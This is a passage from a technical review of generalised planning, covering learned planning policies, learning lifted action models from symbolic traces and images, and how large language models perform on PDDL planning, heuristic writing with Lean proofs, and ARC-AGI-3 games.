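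A relational graph network chooses among the states that the search finds, and the search restarts from the chosen state. The search does not use a readable sketch. It also no longer has IW(1)'s guarantee, because it may discard a state required for the solution.

The second change is to the network's input. The new version encodes all the candidate states together and lists only how each differs from the current state, whereas the older version encodes each candidate separately and in full. The table gives the number of instances solved out of the 900 in the 2023 competition benchmark.

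| Search | Candidates encoded separately | Candidates encoded together |
|---|---|---|
| IW(1) | 463 | 529 |
| Abstracted IW(1) | 457 | 668 |

The search that needed less computation helped only when combined with the new encoding. Together they solved more instances than LAMA's 586. The comparison favours the learned policies somewhat, because the researchers tested five saved versions of each network and reported the best result.

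Most of the new encoding's gain over ordinary IW(1) came from instances that the benchmark classes as hard. In Blocksworld, for example, the number of hard instances solved rose from 5 to all 30. Sokoban remained largely unsolved, with 13 of 90 instances solved.

Too much abstraction can also reduce coverage. In Logistics, coverage fell from 100 to 48 per cent when the researchers replaced specific types such as "truck" with one universal type.

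### Readable rules and large instances

In tests, neural policies have solved much larger instances than learned rules have. They have solved Blocksworld with 488 blocks, while Bonet and Geffner tested their rules on at most 45. But tests can cover only finitely many instances, whereas the proof for the Blocksworld rule of Francès and colleagues covers 488 blocks and every larger number.

Such proofs exist mainly for short policies in simple domains. Francès and colleagues proved theirs by hand, one domain at a time. For harder domains, the hitting-set method guarantees only termination, and its policies are not always easy to read. Its Sokoban policy has 50 rules over 15 features, took almost eight hours to learn and solves eight training instances on a seven-by-seven grid. Bonet and Geffner describe it as highly overfitted. A policy written in a formal language can therefore still overfit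 its training instances.

Even when a policy fails, readable rules help researchers find the cause. The Childsnack policy has only eight rules over six features, so a researcher can take an instance it does not solve and check which condition or effect rules out the necessary step. In Logistics and Rovers, the learner itself identifies a step that its features cannot describe. A neural policy's low score does not indicate where to start looking, so finding the cause takes further experiments.

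## Where objects and predicates come from

All these learned rules refer to predicates, and most of the experiments started from an accurate list of the atoms true in each state. A robot with cameras and sensors has no such list. This is the most serious practical objection to learning over a formal language, because an agent cannot apply a rule that covers any number of packages unless it can tell where the packages are.

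An image of the small Delivery grid is an array of coloured pixels. A learner has to work out which objects it shows: nine cells, a package and the agent. It also needs predicates that describe them, such as holding, and has to identify the objects an action involves, because a button labelled "pick" doesn't specify the package or the cell. Finding useful predicates is called *symbol invention*. Working out which of their atoms are true in a given image is called *grounding*, and it remains a problem even when people supply the predicates.

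### Delivery with less and less information

*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* uses Delivery to show how a combination of SIFT and SYNTH can trade information about actions for information about states.

| Actions in the data | What the learner must observe | What it invents |
|---|---|---|
| move(c, c′), pick(p, c), drop(p, c) | Nothing else | Positions of agent and packages, holding |
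| move(c′), pick(p), drop | Nothing else | The same |
| right, up and so on, pick(p), drop | The agent's position and the layout of the grid | Positions of packages, holding |
| right, up and so on, pick, drop | The same, plus any package in the agent's cell | Holding |

In the second row, a move specifies only the destination. The learner tests the hypothesis that each move makes some atom true for the destination and false for the cell where it was previously true. This hypothesis fits the data, and the atom means "the agent is here". The learner can now fill in the cell missing from pick(p) and use it to learn where the packages are.

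The last row also requires that no cell contains more than one package. This row is the closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, where actions usually have no arguments. But the cells and packages still have names in the data, so none of the four cases tests whether a program can find the objects.

### An agent made of two cells

Observing every object and every atom may still not be enough. In their tutorial, Bonet and Geffner describe an agent that occupies two cells, one above the other, and moves one step up, down, left or right. The state records which cells are green, meaning that the agent occupies them, and which cells are above or to the right of which. The rule for moving right is short:

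- *Preconditions:* a and b are green, a is above b, c is to the right of a, and d is to the right of b.
- *Effects:* c and d become green, and a and b stop being green.

If the agent is in c12 and c22, the only choice that fits is a = c12 and b = c22. SYNTH cannot learn this rule because it has to identify the cells one at a time, and "a green cell" fits both. "A green cell above another green cell" would fit only c12, but it uses the second, still unidentified cell in two atoms, one for its colour and one for its position. Jansen and colleagues allow such an object to appear in only one atom because evaluating unrestricted descriptions is NP-hard.

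A person could add a predicate for a green cell with no green cell above it. Only a satisfies it, and b is then the green cell below a. However, the learner would have to invent this predicate itself, and it works only for some shapes. If the agent's two cells lie side by side, neither has a green cell above it, so the predicate fits both. A predicate for the leftmost green cell would work in that case but fail when the agent is upright.

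The rule "Every green cell moves one step to the right" covers agents of any shape, but a STRIPS schema can change only a fixed number of atoms, so a three-cell agent needs a different schema from a smaller one. Some extensions of PDDL allow an effect to apply to every object that meets a condition, but SYNTH and DIAS do not learn such effects.

Bonet and Geffner write that DIAS cannot express the two-cell movement either, because the preconditions it learns can use only the given predicates, even though its graph network can identify the cells that change. This explanation is puzzling for the upright agent, because the rule above uses only given predicates and needs four of DIAS's five slots. It is more convincing for an agent whose shape can vary.

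### Learning from images without predicates

LatPlan, described in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2022), is the best-known early system for learning planning models from images. One network compresses each image into a list of true-or-false values, and another reconstructs the image from the list. The system then learns how actions change these values. In one example, a photograph is cut into a three-by-three sliding puzzle. LatPlan trains on unlabelled pairs of images taken before and after valid moves, and can then plan from an image of the starting position to an image of the goal.

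LatPlan doesn't need people to supply objects, predicates or action names, but the values it learns apply only to a single set of objects. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) points out that its models therefore do not transfer to a different number of objects or to images in a different style. The models are also hard to check, because the values have no readable meaning.

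*STRIPS-WM* (2026) describes a newer system with a similar limit. It builds a graph of states from images, finds true-or-false properties that account for the actions in the graph, and trains a classifier to recognise these properties in new images. Breadth-first search then finds a plan. The properties describe whole states of one problem and have no variables that could stand for new objects.

### ROSAME and its successor

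*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Lifted Action Models from Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2024) starts with much more information. People give its system, ROSAME, the objects, the predicates, and the name and argument types of every action. The data are sequences of images, along with the complete action taken after each image and the atoms that are true in the final state.

An image network estimates the probability of every atom in each image. For each atom that could appear in an action schema, ROSAME learns the probabilities of four cases: the atom plays no part, it becomes true, it is a precondition that stays true, or it is a precondition that becomes false. If an atom has probability p before an action, its predicted probability afterwards is

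p′ = p · (1 − del) + (1 − p) · add,

where del and add are the probabilities that the action makes the atom false or true.

Suppose the image network gives holding(p1) a probability of 0.8, and the agent then drops p1. If del is 0.9 and add is 0, the action model predicts 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08 for the next image. If the image network gives 0.5 for that image, gradient descent adjusts both the network and the action model to bring the two values closer. The labelled final state prevents trivial solutions in which nothing changes. It also corrects the estimate for the image before it, which then corrects the one before that.

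The 2026 version needs no action labels, but it needs the first state as well as the last. Another network predicts each action from the estimated states before and after it. Errors in these predictions can reinforce one another. In Blocksworld, for instance, picking a block up from the table looks much like taking it off another block, so confusing the two is penalised only slightly. Xi and colleagues therefore pass three or four sequences at a time to a solver, which searches for states, actions and schemas that obey the rules of STRIPS exactly and stay as close as possible to the networks' estimates. The solver's answers are then used as training targets, with less weight given to older ones.

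The table shows how many entries in the learned schemas differed from the hand-written ones, and what share of atoms and actions the networks identified correctly. The images are either grids of handwritten digits and letters or simple computer drawings.

| Domain | 2024: schema errors | 2024: atoms | 2026: schema errors | 2026: atoms | 2026: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, digits | 0 | 98.3% | 0 | 97.8% | 85.3% |
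| Blocksworld, drawings | 0 | 97.8% | 0 | 99.3% | 88.7% |
| Gripper | 0 | 90.5% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 0 | 96.4% | 0 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 1 | 99.6% | 0 | 98.6% | 81.4% |
| 8-puzzle | 4 | 99.8% | 0 | 99.8% | 92.6% |

The five schema errors in 2024 are harmless extra preconditions, such as requiring a disk to lie on something larger before it can move. The 2026 sequences had only three to nine actions. In the three-action Blocksworld sequences, the system was given the first and last states and had to recognise only the two in between.

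The learned schemas apply to any number of objects, but the image network has one output for each atom in a fixed set. A network trained on five blocks, for example, has no output for "block 6 is on block 2". These experiments therefore produced action models that can generalise structurally, but not complete systems that can plan from pictures of larger problems.

VISA (Rakhman, Schulte and Geffner, 2026) also learns from sequences of images. The tutorial groups it with LatPlan and the newer ROSAME, and calls this kind of learning challenging. *From pixels to plans* (Maiworm, 2026) investigates a pipeline that identifies objects in images of grid worlds and then derives a planning model.

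### What each method starts with

| Method | Objects | Predicates | Action arguments | Information about states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonet and Geffner's graph method | Invented | Invented | Invented | Complete graph of states |
| SIFT | Given | Invented | Given | None |
| SYNTH | Given | Mostly given | Partly found | Observed atoms |
| DIAS | Given | Given | Found | All atoms |
| ROSAME, 2024 | Given | Given | Given | Images and final state |
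| ROSAME, 2026 | Given | Given | Types given, objects found | Images, first and last states |
| LatPlan | None | Properties of one instance | None | Pairs of images |

Only the graph method invents objects, predicates and arguments together. But someone must first determine which observations show the same state, which is difficult with camera images. SIFT's predicates hold for any number of objects, but deciding which arguments to record for each action takes some knowledge of the domain.

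### Noise, hidden state and continuous control

Image recognition makes mistakes, so a learner has to tolerate wrong atoms. The noise experiments in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* averaged four wrong atoms per transition, at least as many as the real changes. DIAS still learned four of the 14 domains exactly in at least one of five runs. More training data helped in only one of the five domains where the researchers tried it.

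In Blocksworld with digits, the 2026 version of ROSAME misjudged 2.2 per cent of the 36 atoms per image, which is about 0.8 atoms per image, or 1.6 per transition between two images. DIAS failed in Blocksworld with even one wrong atom per transition, so it would probably also fail if given the output of a separately trained image network of this accuracy. ROSAME found the right schemas by learning them together with the image network. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different versions of Blocksworld and real recognition errors are not random.

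Hidden state is a different problem, since even a clear image may not show everything. If a package is in one of two closed boxes, each location has a probability of one half. ROSAME stores a separate probability for each atom, so it cannot represent that the package is in exactly one box. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) learns probabilistic action schemas from recorded images that do not fully determine the state. Its method is based on hidden Markov models, which treat the true state as an unobserved variable that changes over time.

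The strongest guarantee for hidden state applies to symbolic input. The extended SYNTH can learn a correct sliding-puzzle model when it observes only the empty cell and the tiles involved in the available moves in each state. It accepts a description only if the description would identify the same single object whatever the hidden atoms were. The general theorem assumes that the observed atoms are correct, that the agent can always return to its starting state, and that the learner can work out the missing predicates and arguments one after another.

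*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) learns symbolic models for continuous robot control from a handful of short demonstrations recorded as images. A pretrained vision-language model helps supply the predicates, and a planner can then plan for goals that were not in the demonstrations. The robot already has its low-level skills, so the method learns only when to use each skill and what it achieves.

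An action model needs numbers to represent quantities such as fuel. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that learns such models while acting. The program keeps a cautious model and a more optimistic one for exploration, and its models were good enough to solve most problems in several standard numeric domains. This work extends the language to numbers but does not address images or continuous movement.

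### Whether perception is a separate problem

If perception is a technical problem, as Geffner believes, one component can recognise the atoms while schemas and policies handle generalisation. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) offers some support for this. People supply the predicates, a vision-language model identifies which atoms are true in an image, and general-purpose search finds the plan. This works better than having the vision-language model plan directly. ROSAME's results also suggest that a network can learn to recognise known predicates from very few labelled states.

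Alternatively, finding the right symbols may be the hard part of generalising. The atoms that repaired the Logistics policies support this view. They followed from the original atoms, so they provided a more convenient vocabulary but no new information about the state. Similarly, one additional predicate makes the two-cell agent's movement easy for SYNTH to learn.

The evidence favours separating grounding (recognising predicates that people have chosen) from invention (choosing the predicates). Grounding looks like a vision problem, even if it works better when the system learns the action model at the same time. Invention is harder to separate from generalisation, because LatPlan's symbols are good enough for planning in one puzzle but useless in a larger one. A direct test would train a system on images of up to five blocks without giving it predicates, then check whether the predicates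 it invents work in images of twenty.

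## Large pretrained models and the objection from scale

Researchers design relational networks, predicates and feature grammars by hand. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power outperform such designs in the long run. In his view, 70 years of AI research show that these methods are the most effective by a large margin. In chess, one of his examples, many researchers had built human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search.

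The objection applies to both architectures and languages, because relational graph networks build in assumptions about objects and policy languages about the form of a good rule. If Sutton is right, a general network with enough data and computation will overtake both. Large language models (LLMs) are the obvious candidates, because they use a nearly standard transformer, which was not designed for planning.

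The chess example only partly supports the objection from scale. Computation replaced human advice about good play, but the program could search deeply only because its programmers had given it the exact rules of chess.

### Writing out whole plans

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested how well LLMs plan without tools. Each model received a PDDL domain, one instance and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt to write the whole plan, and a separate program checked the result. The 360 instances were new, but their sizes followed the test set of the 2023 planning competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

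In a second version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test, renaming "on" to "pred7" and "stack" to "act3". Renaming does not affect a classical planner, but it removes the clues that an LLM could take from the English words. The table gives the number of instances solved, including results that Corrêa and colleagues added in 2026.

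| Model or planner | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic, the lift domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every instance of Spanner and all but one in Childsnack, where plans repeat the same pattern many times. But it solved only 16 of 45 instances in Rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

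Memory of familiar domains might explain some of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport under the random names, but never the other four domains. However, it solved seven fewer instances in each group of four domains after renaming, so recognition does not seem to have helped much.

Specialised networks still had an advantage in some domains. GSP, the relational network that Aichmüller and colleagues trained with best-first search, solved every Blocksworld instance in the competition's test set, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 instances of similar sizes. But GSP needed a separate training run for each domain, whereas the same LLM attempted all eight.

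Newer models have since replaced all the LLMs in the table. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) tested several of them in October 2026, again without tools. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 100 per cent on both execution and coordination. The models were prompted for the shortest plan, but these three produced plans that were on average 8 to 13 moves longer than that. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 95 per cent on execution and 63 per cent on coordination.

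*MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of topological problems, is harder for current models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on its planning tasks, 49.8 per cent. It scored 82 per cent on the easy level, where people scored almost 100. Neither benchmark retests the large PDDL instances, so the table above probably understates what current models can do on them.

### Small transformers trained for one domain

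Rossetti and colleagues presented PlanGPT in 2024. They trained it from scratch for each domain to generate a plan from an initial state and a goal. Geffner and Bonet describe it as a GPT-2 model with about 83 million parameters. Each object needs an entry in a vocabulary fixed at training, which limits how many objects a problem can contain. The state, goal and plan must also fit into 2,048 tokens. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, PlanGPT solved none of the larger instances.

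A large pretrained model can represent an unfamiliar object name as a sequence of smaller tokens, so it can at least accept as input an instance with more blocks than any in its training data.

*Planning with Transformers* (2026) also trains a separate transformer for each puzzle. The model for a simple Blocksworld solved every test instance. On the Tower of Hanoi, the success rate fell from 92 to 41 per cent as the share of data held out of training rose from 5 to 50 per cent. These models belong to the same broad family of architectures as the LLMs, so the transformer alone cannot explain the LLMs' results, and this supports Sutton's argument.

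### Programs that guide a search

Instead of writing a new plan for each instance, an LLM could write one program for the whole domain. For Delivery, the program could be a loop that fetches the nearest undelivered package until none remains. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write such programs in Python. They ran each program on training instances and returned any errors to the model for correction. Two training instances were often enough to produce a program that generalised well.

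An LLM can also write a *heuristic*, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. One method samples 25 heuristics for each domain and keeps the one that solves the most training instances. But a low score does not identify what the LLM should fix. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) instead give the LLM a specific counterexample.

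The heuristics are meant to work with *hill climbing*, which always moves to a state with a lower heuristic value and never backtracks. A checking program therefore follows every value-lowering path on the training instances. If it reaches a non-goal state where no action lowers the value, it stops and sends the LLM that state and the values of all its next states.

One counterexample came from Blocksworld. Block b1 is on b2, b3 is on b4, and the goal is to swap b1 and b3. The first heuristic counts two actions for each misplaced block, so the starting value is 2 × 2 = 4. Picking up b3 completes one of those actions, but the heuristic then adds 2 because b1 still covers the place where b3 should go, which gives 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. Picking up b1 also gives 5, so hill climbing stops at the start. The final heuristic detects at the start that each block is in the other's way and adds the 2 then,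 so the value falls from 6 to 5 after either pick-up.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an average of 3.4 heuristics per domain before one passed. On the competition's 900 test instances, the final heuristics solved an average of 623 by hill climbing. The best of 25 sampled heuristics solved 573, even with best-first search. When the repair loop reported only which instance the heuristic had failed to solve, instead of giving a counterexample, hill climbing solved 412.

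Only one of the 2,700 test runs stopped because no action lowered the value. All the other failures were timeouts. This is good evidence of generalisation, but when a run times out, the property remains untested on the rest of the path. In Sokoban, 60 of the 90 instances timed out. A Python heuristic can also run its own search, so hill climbing does not guarantee that the program finds a plan quickly.

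### The same model with and without a program

The two studies used the same LLM and similar test instances from eight shared domains. The table compares their coverage in per cent.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro writes each plan | Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 76 | 86 |
| Childsnack | 98 | 80 |
| Floortile | 56 | 45 |
| Miconic | 80 | 100 |
| Rovers | 36 | 47 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 33 |
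| Spanner | 100 | 83 |
| Transport | 67 | 76 |
| All eight | 68 | 69 |

The comparison is rough because the instances and computing limits differed, but overall coverage is almost the same. Writing a program did not make the model solve more instances. The heuristic's failures in Childsnack were all timeouts. Hill climbing has to evaluate every successor state, and Childsnack can have millions of them, whereas an LLM that writes the plan directly does not have to list them.

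The program takes much less computation to use, because a few calls to the LLM cover the whole domain and the heuristic then runs on an ordinary processor. Researchers can also try to prove the program correct.

### Proofs that cover every size

To prove that a program works for a whole class of instances, researchers first have to define the class. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) points out that PDDL cannot do this, and researchers usually rely on a fixed set of instances or the code of an instance generator. Geffner and Bonet give the example of a Blocksworld state where A is on B, B is on C and C is on A, which is impossible but not ruled out by the domain. They conclude that general policies have to be learned from sample instances, because nobody has written down the specification that a proof or an automatic construction would need.

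*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) has the LLM write the missing conditions too. The system looks for shortest plans. The search method A\* is guaranteed to find one if its heuristic is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining distance. For each domain, GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic, a proof that it is admissible, and a list of conditions that an instance must meet for the proof to apply. All three are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

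The heuristic for Miconic is 2W + R + F, where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number in the lift, and F is the number of floors the lift still has to visit, not counting its current one. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, and another from 3 to 2. The heuristic gives 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan has 7 actions, because the lift must visit one of the floors twice. No action lowers the heuristic by more than 1, and its value at the goal is 0, so the heuristic never exceeds the number of actions left. This argument works for any number of passengers and floors.

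A separate program rejects any submission that skips part of the proof. Before each search, LeanPlan also checks that the new instance meets the conditions. These checks found a mistake in the competition's training set, a Floortile instance in which a tile was listed as clear although a robot stood on it.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced a valid heuristic and proof for all ten competition domains and for three new ones that had not been public, for about $17 per domain on average. The table compares LeanPlan with Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans.

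| Test instances | LeanPlan | Scorpion |
|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains (900) | 281 | 221 |
| Three new domains (270) | 67 | 51 |
| Competition instances larger than any in training (595) | 53 | 13 |

The results in the new domains show that the LLM was not simply recalling published heuristics. More than half of LeanPlan's lead in the competition domains comes from Spanner, where it detects when too few spanners remain. Scorpion solved more instances than LeanPlan in four of the ten domains.

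The proof covers instances of every size, but it guarantees only that any plan LeanPlan finds is a shortest one. As the last row shows, LeanPlan found no plan within five minutes on 542 of the 595 larger instances. This guarantee also depends on LeanPlan's PDDL reader and its definition of what PDDL means, neither of which Lean checks.

Mathematics offers a parallel, since LLMs increasingly write proofs in Lean and similar proof-checking systems, as Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues point out.

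### Games without instructions

In all these studies, people supplied the objects, predicates and action schemas. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games, supplies none of them. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of available actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each public game has six to ten levels. Later levels reuse the rules of earlier ones in more complex layouts and can add new mechanisms, so a player needs structural generalisation and has to keep learning.

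*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by squaring the player's efficiency relative to people. If the human baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, its efficiency is one half and it scores 25 per cent. Only actions in the game count, so reasoning between moves does not lower the score.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, lists current scores in *Results*. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7. Smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, scored 2.8 per cent in October.

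A score of 100 per cent is better than a typical person's result, because the baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it and excludes everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 first attempts at the 25 public games. People finished the whole game in 145 of those attempts (42 per cent), and at least two people solved each game.

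Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent when the model could carry forward only its visible notes, and 99.9 per cent when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8 per cent in July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing that score with 99.9 per cent, because GPT-5.6 took the test with visible notes only, so the comparable score for GPT-6 Astra is 62.7 per cent.

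GPT-6 Astra did this without running any code, but its notes came to resemble a formal language. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. The notation was compact and precise, but no program checked its meaning.

### World models written as code

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, have the LLM write its understanding of a game as a program. The program turns the coloured grid into objects and relations, and predicts what each action will do. The system, also called Schema, uses it in four steps:

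1. The LLM writes or revises the program.
2. Schema replays every earlier move and reports any wrong prediction.
3. A search inside the program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a chosen target.
4. Schema carries out the actions one at a time and stops at the first result that the program did not predict.

On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent with ordinary coding tools and 99.2 per cent with Schema. Zeng and colleagues tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that take people the most actions to find out which parts of Schema mattered.

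| Version of Schema | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| Description in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No replay of earlier moves | 62.3 |
| No search inside the program | 59.2 |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4 |

Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points. In one level, where the player has to fit pieces together without overlaps, the version with prose took 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the complete version. But the score fell most when the system continued with a plan after a prediction had failed. Much of Schema's advantage therefore comes from checking predictions against the game, which an exact program makes easy.

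Schema's advantage also shrinks as the model reasons more. DiG-bench is another set of games with hidden rules, presented as short strings of text. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic setup and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic setup and all 21 with Schema.

### Which side the results support

The results support Sutton's view of how to find a general solution. Standard relational networks and Bonet and Geffner's feature pool were both too limited for Rovers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a heuristic for Rovers in Python, which has no such limit, without anyone designing a feature grammar or a special architecture. That heuristic still solved only 47 per cent of the instances, so scale has not solved structural generalisation in every domain.

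They support Geffner's view of what to run once the solution has been found. LeanPlan solves each new instance by running an expression with known semantics, without calling the LLM. Because the semantics are known, a proof can cover instances of every size. No comparable proof exists for plans that an LLM writes directly, so each plan must be checked separately.

The evidence that a formal language improves coverage is weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many instances with programs as without them, and GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 without writing any. In the earlier studies of racing cars and Karel, much of the programs' advantage turned out to come from how the networks had been trained. If models keep improving, the main benefits of a formal language may be that it lowers cost and makes proof possible.

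Pretrained models also do not meet Geffner's aim of learning without human background knowledge. Their training data contain planning textbooks and a great deal of code. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers, which it may have learned from these data. The most successful mixed systems still rely on hand-made structure, since people spent decades designing PDDL, Python and Lean.
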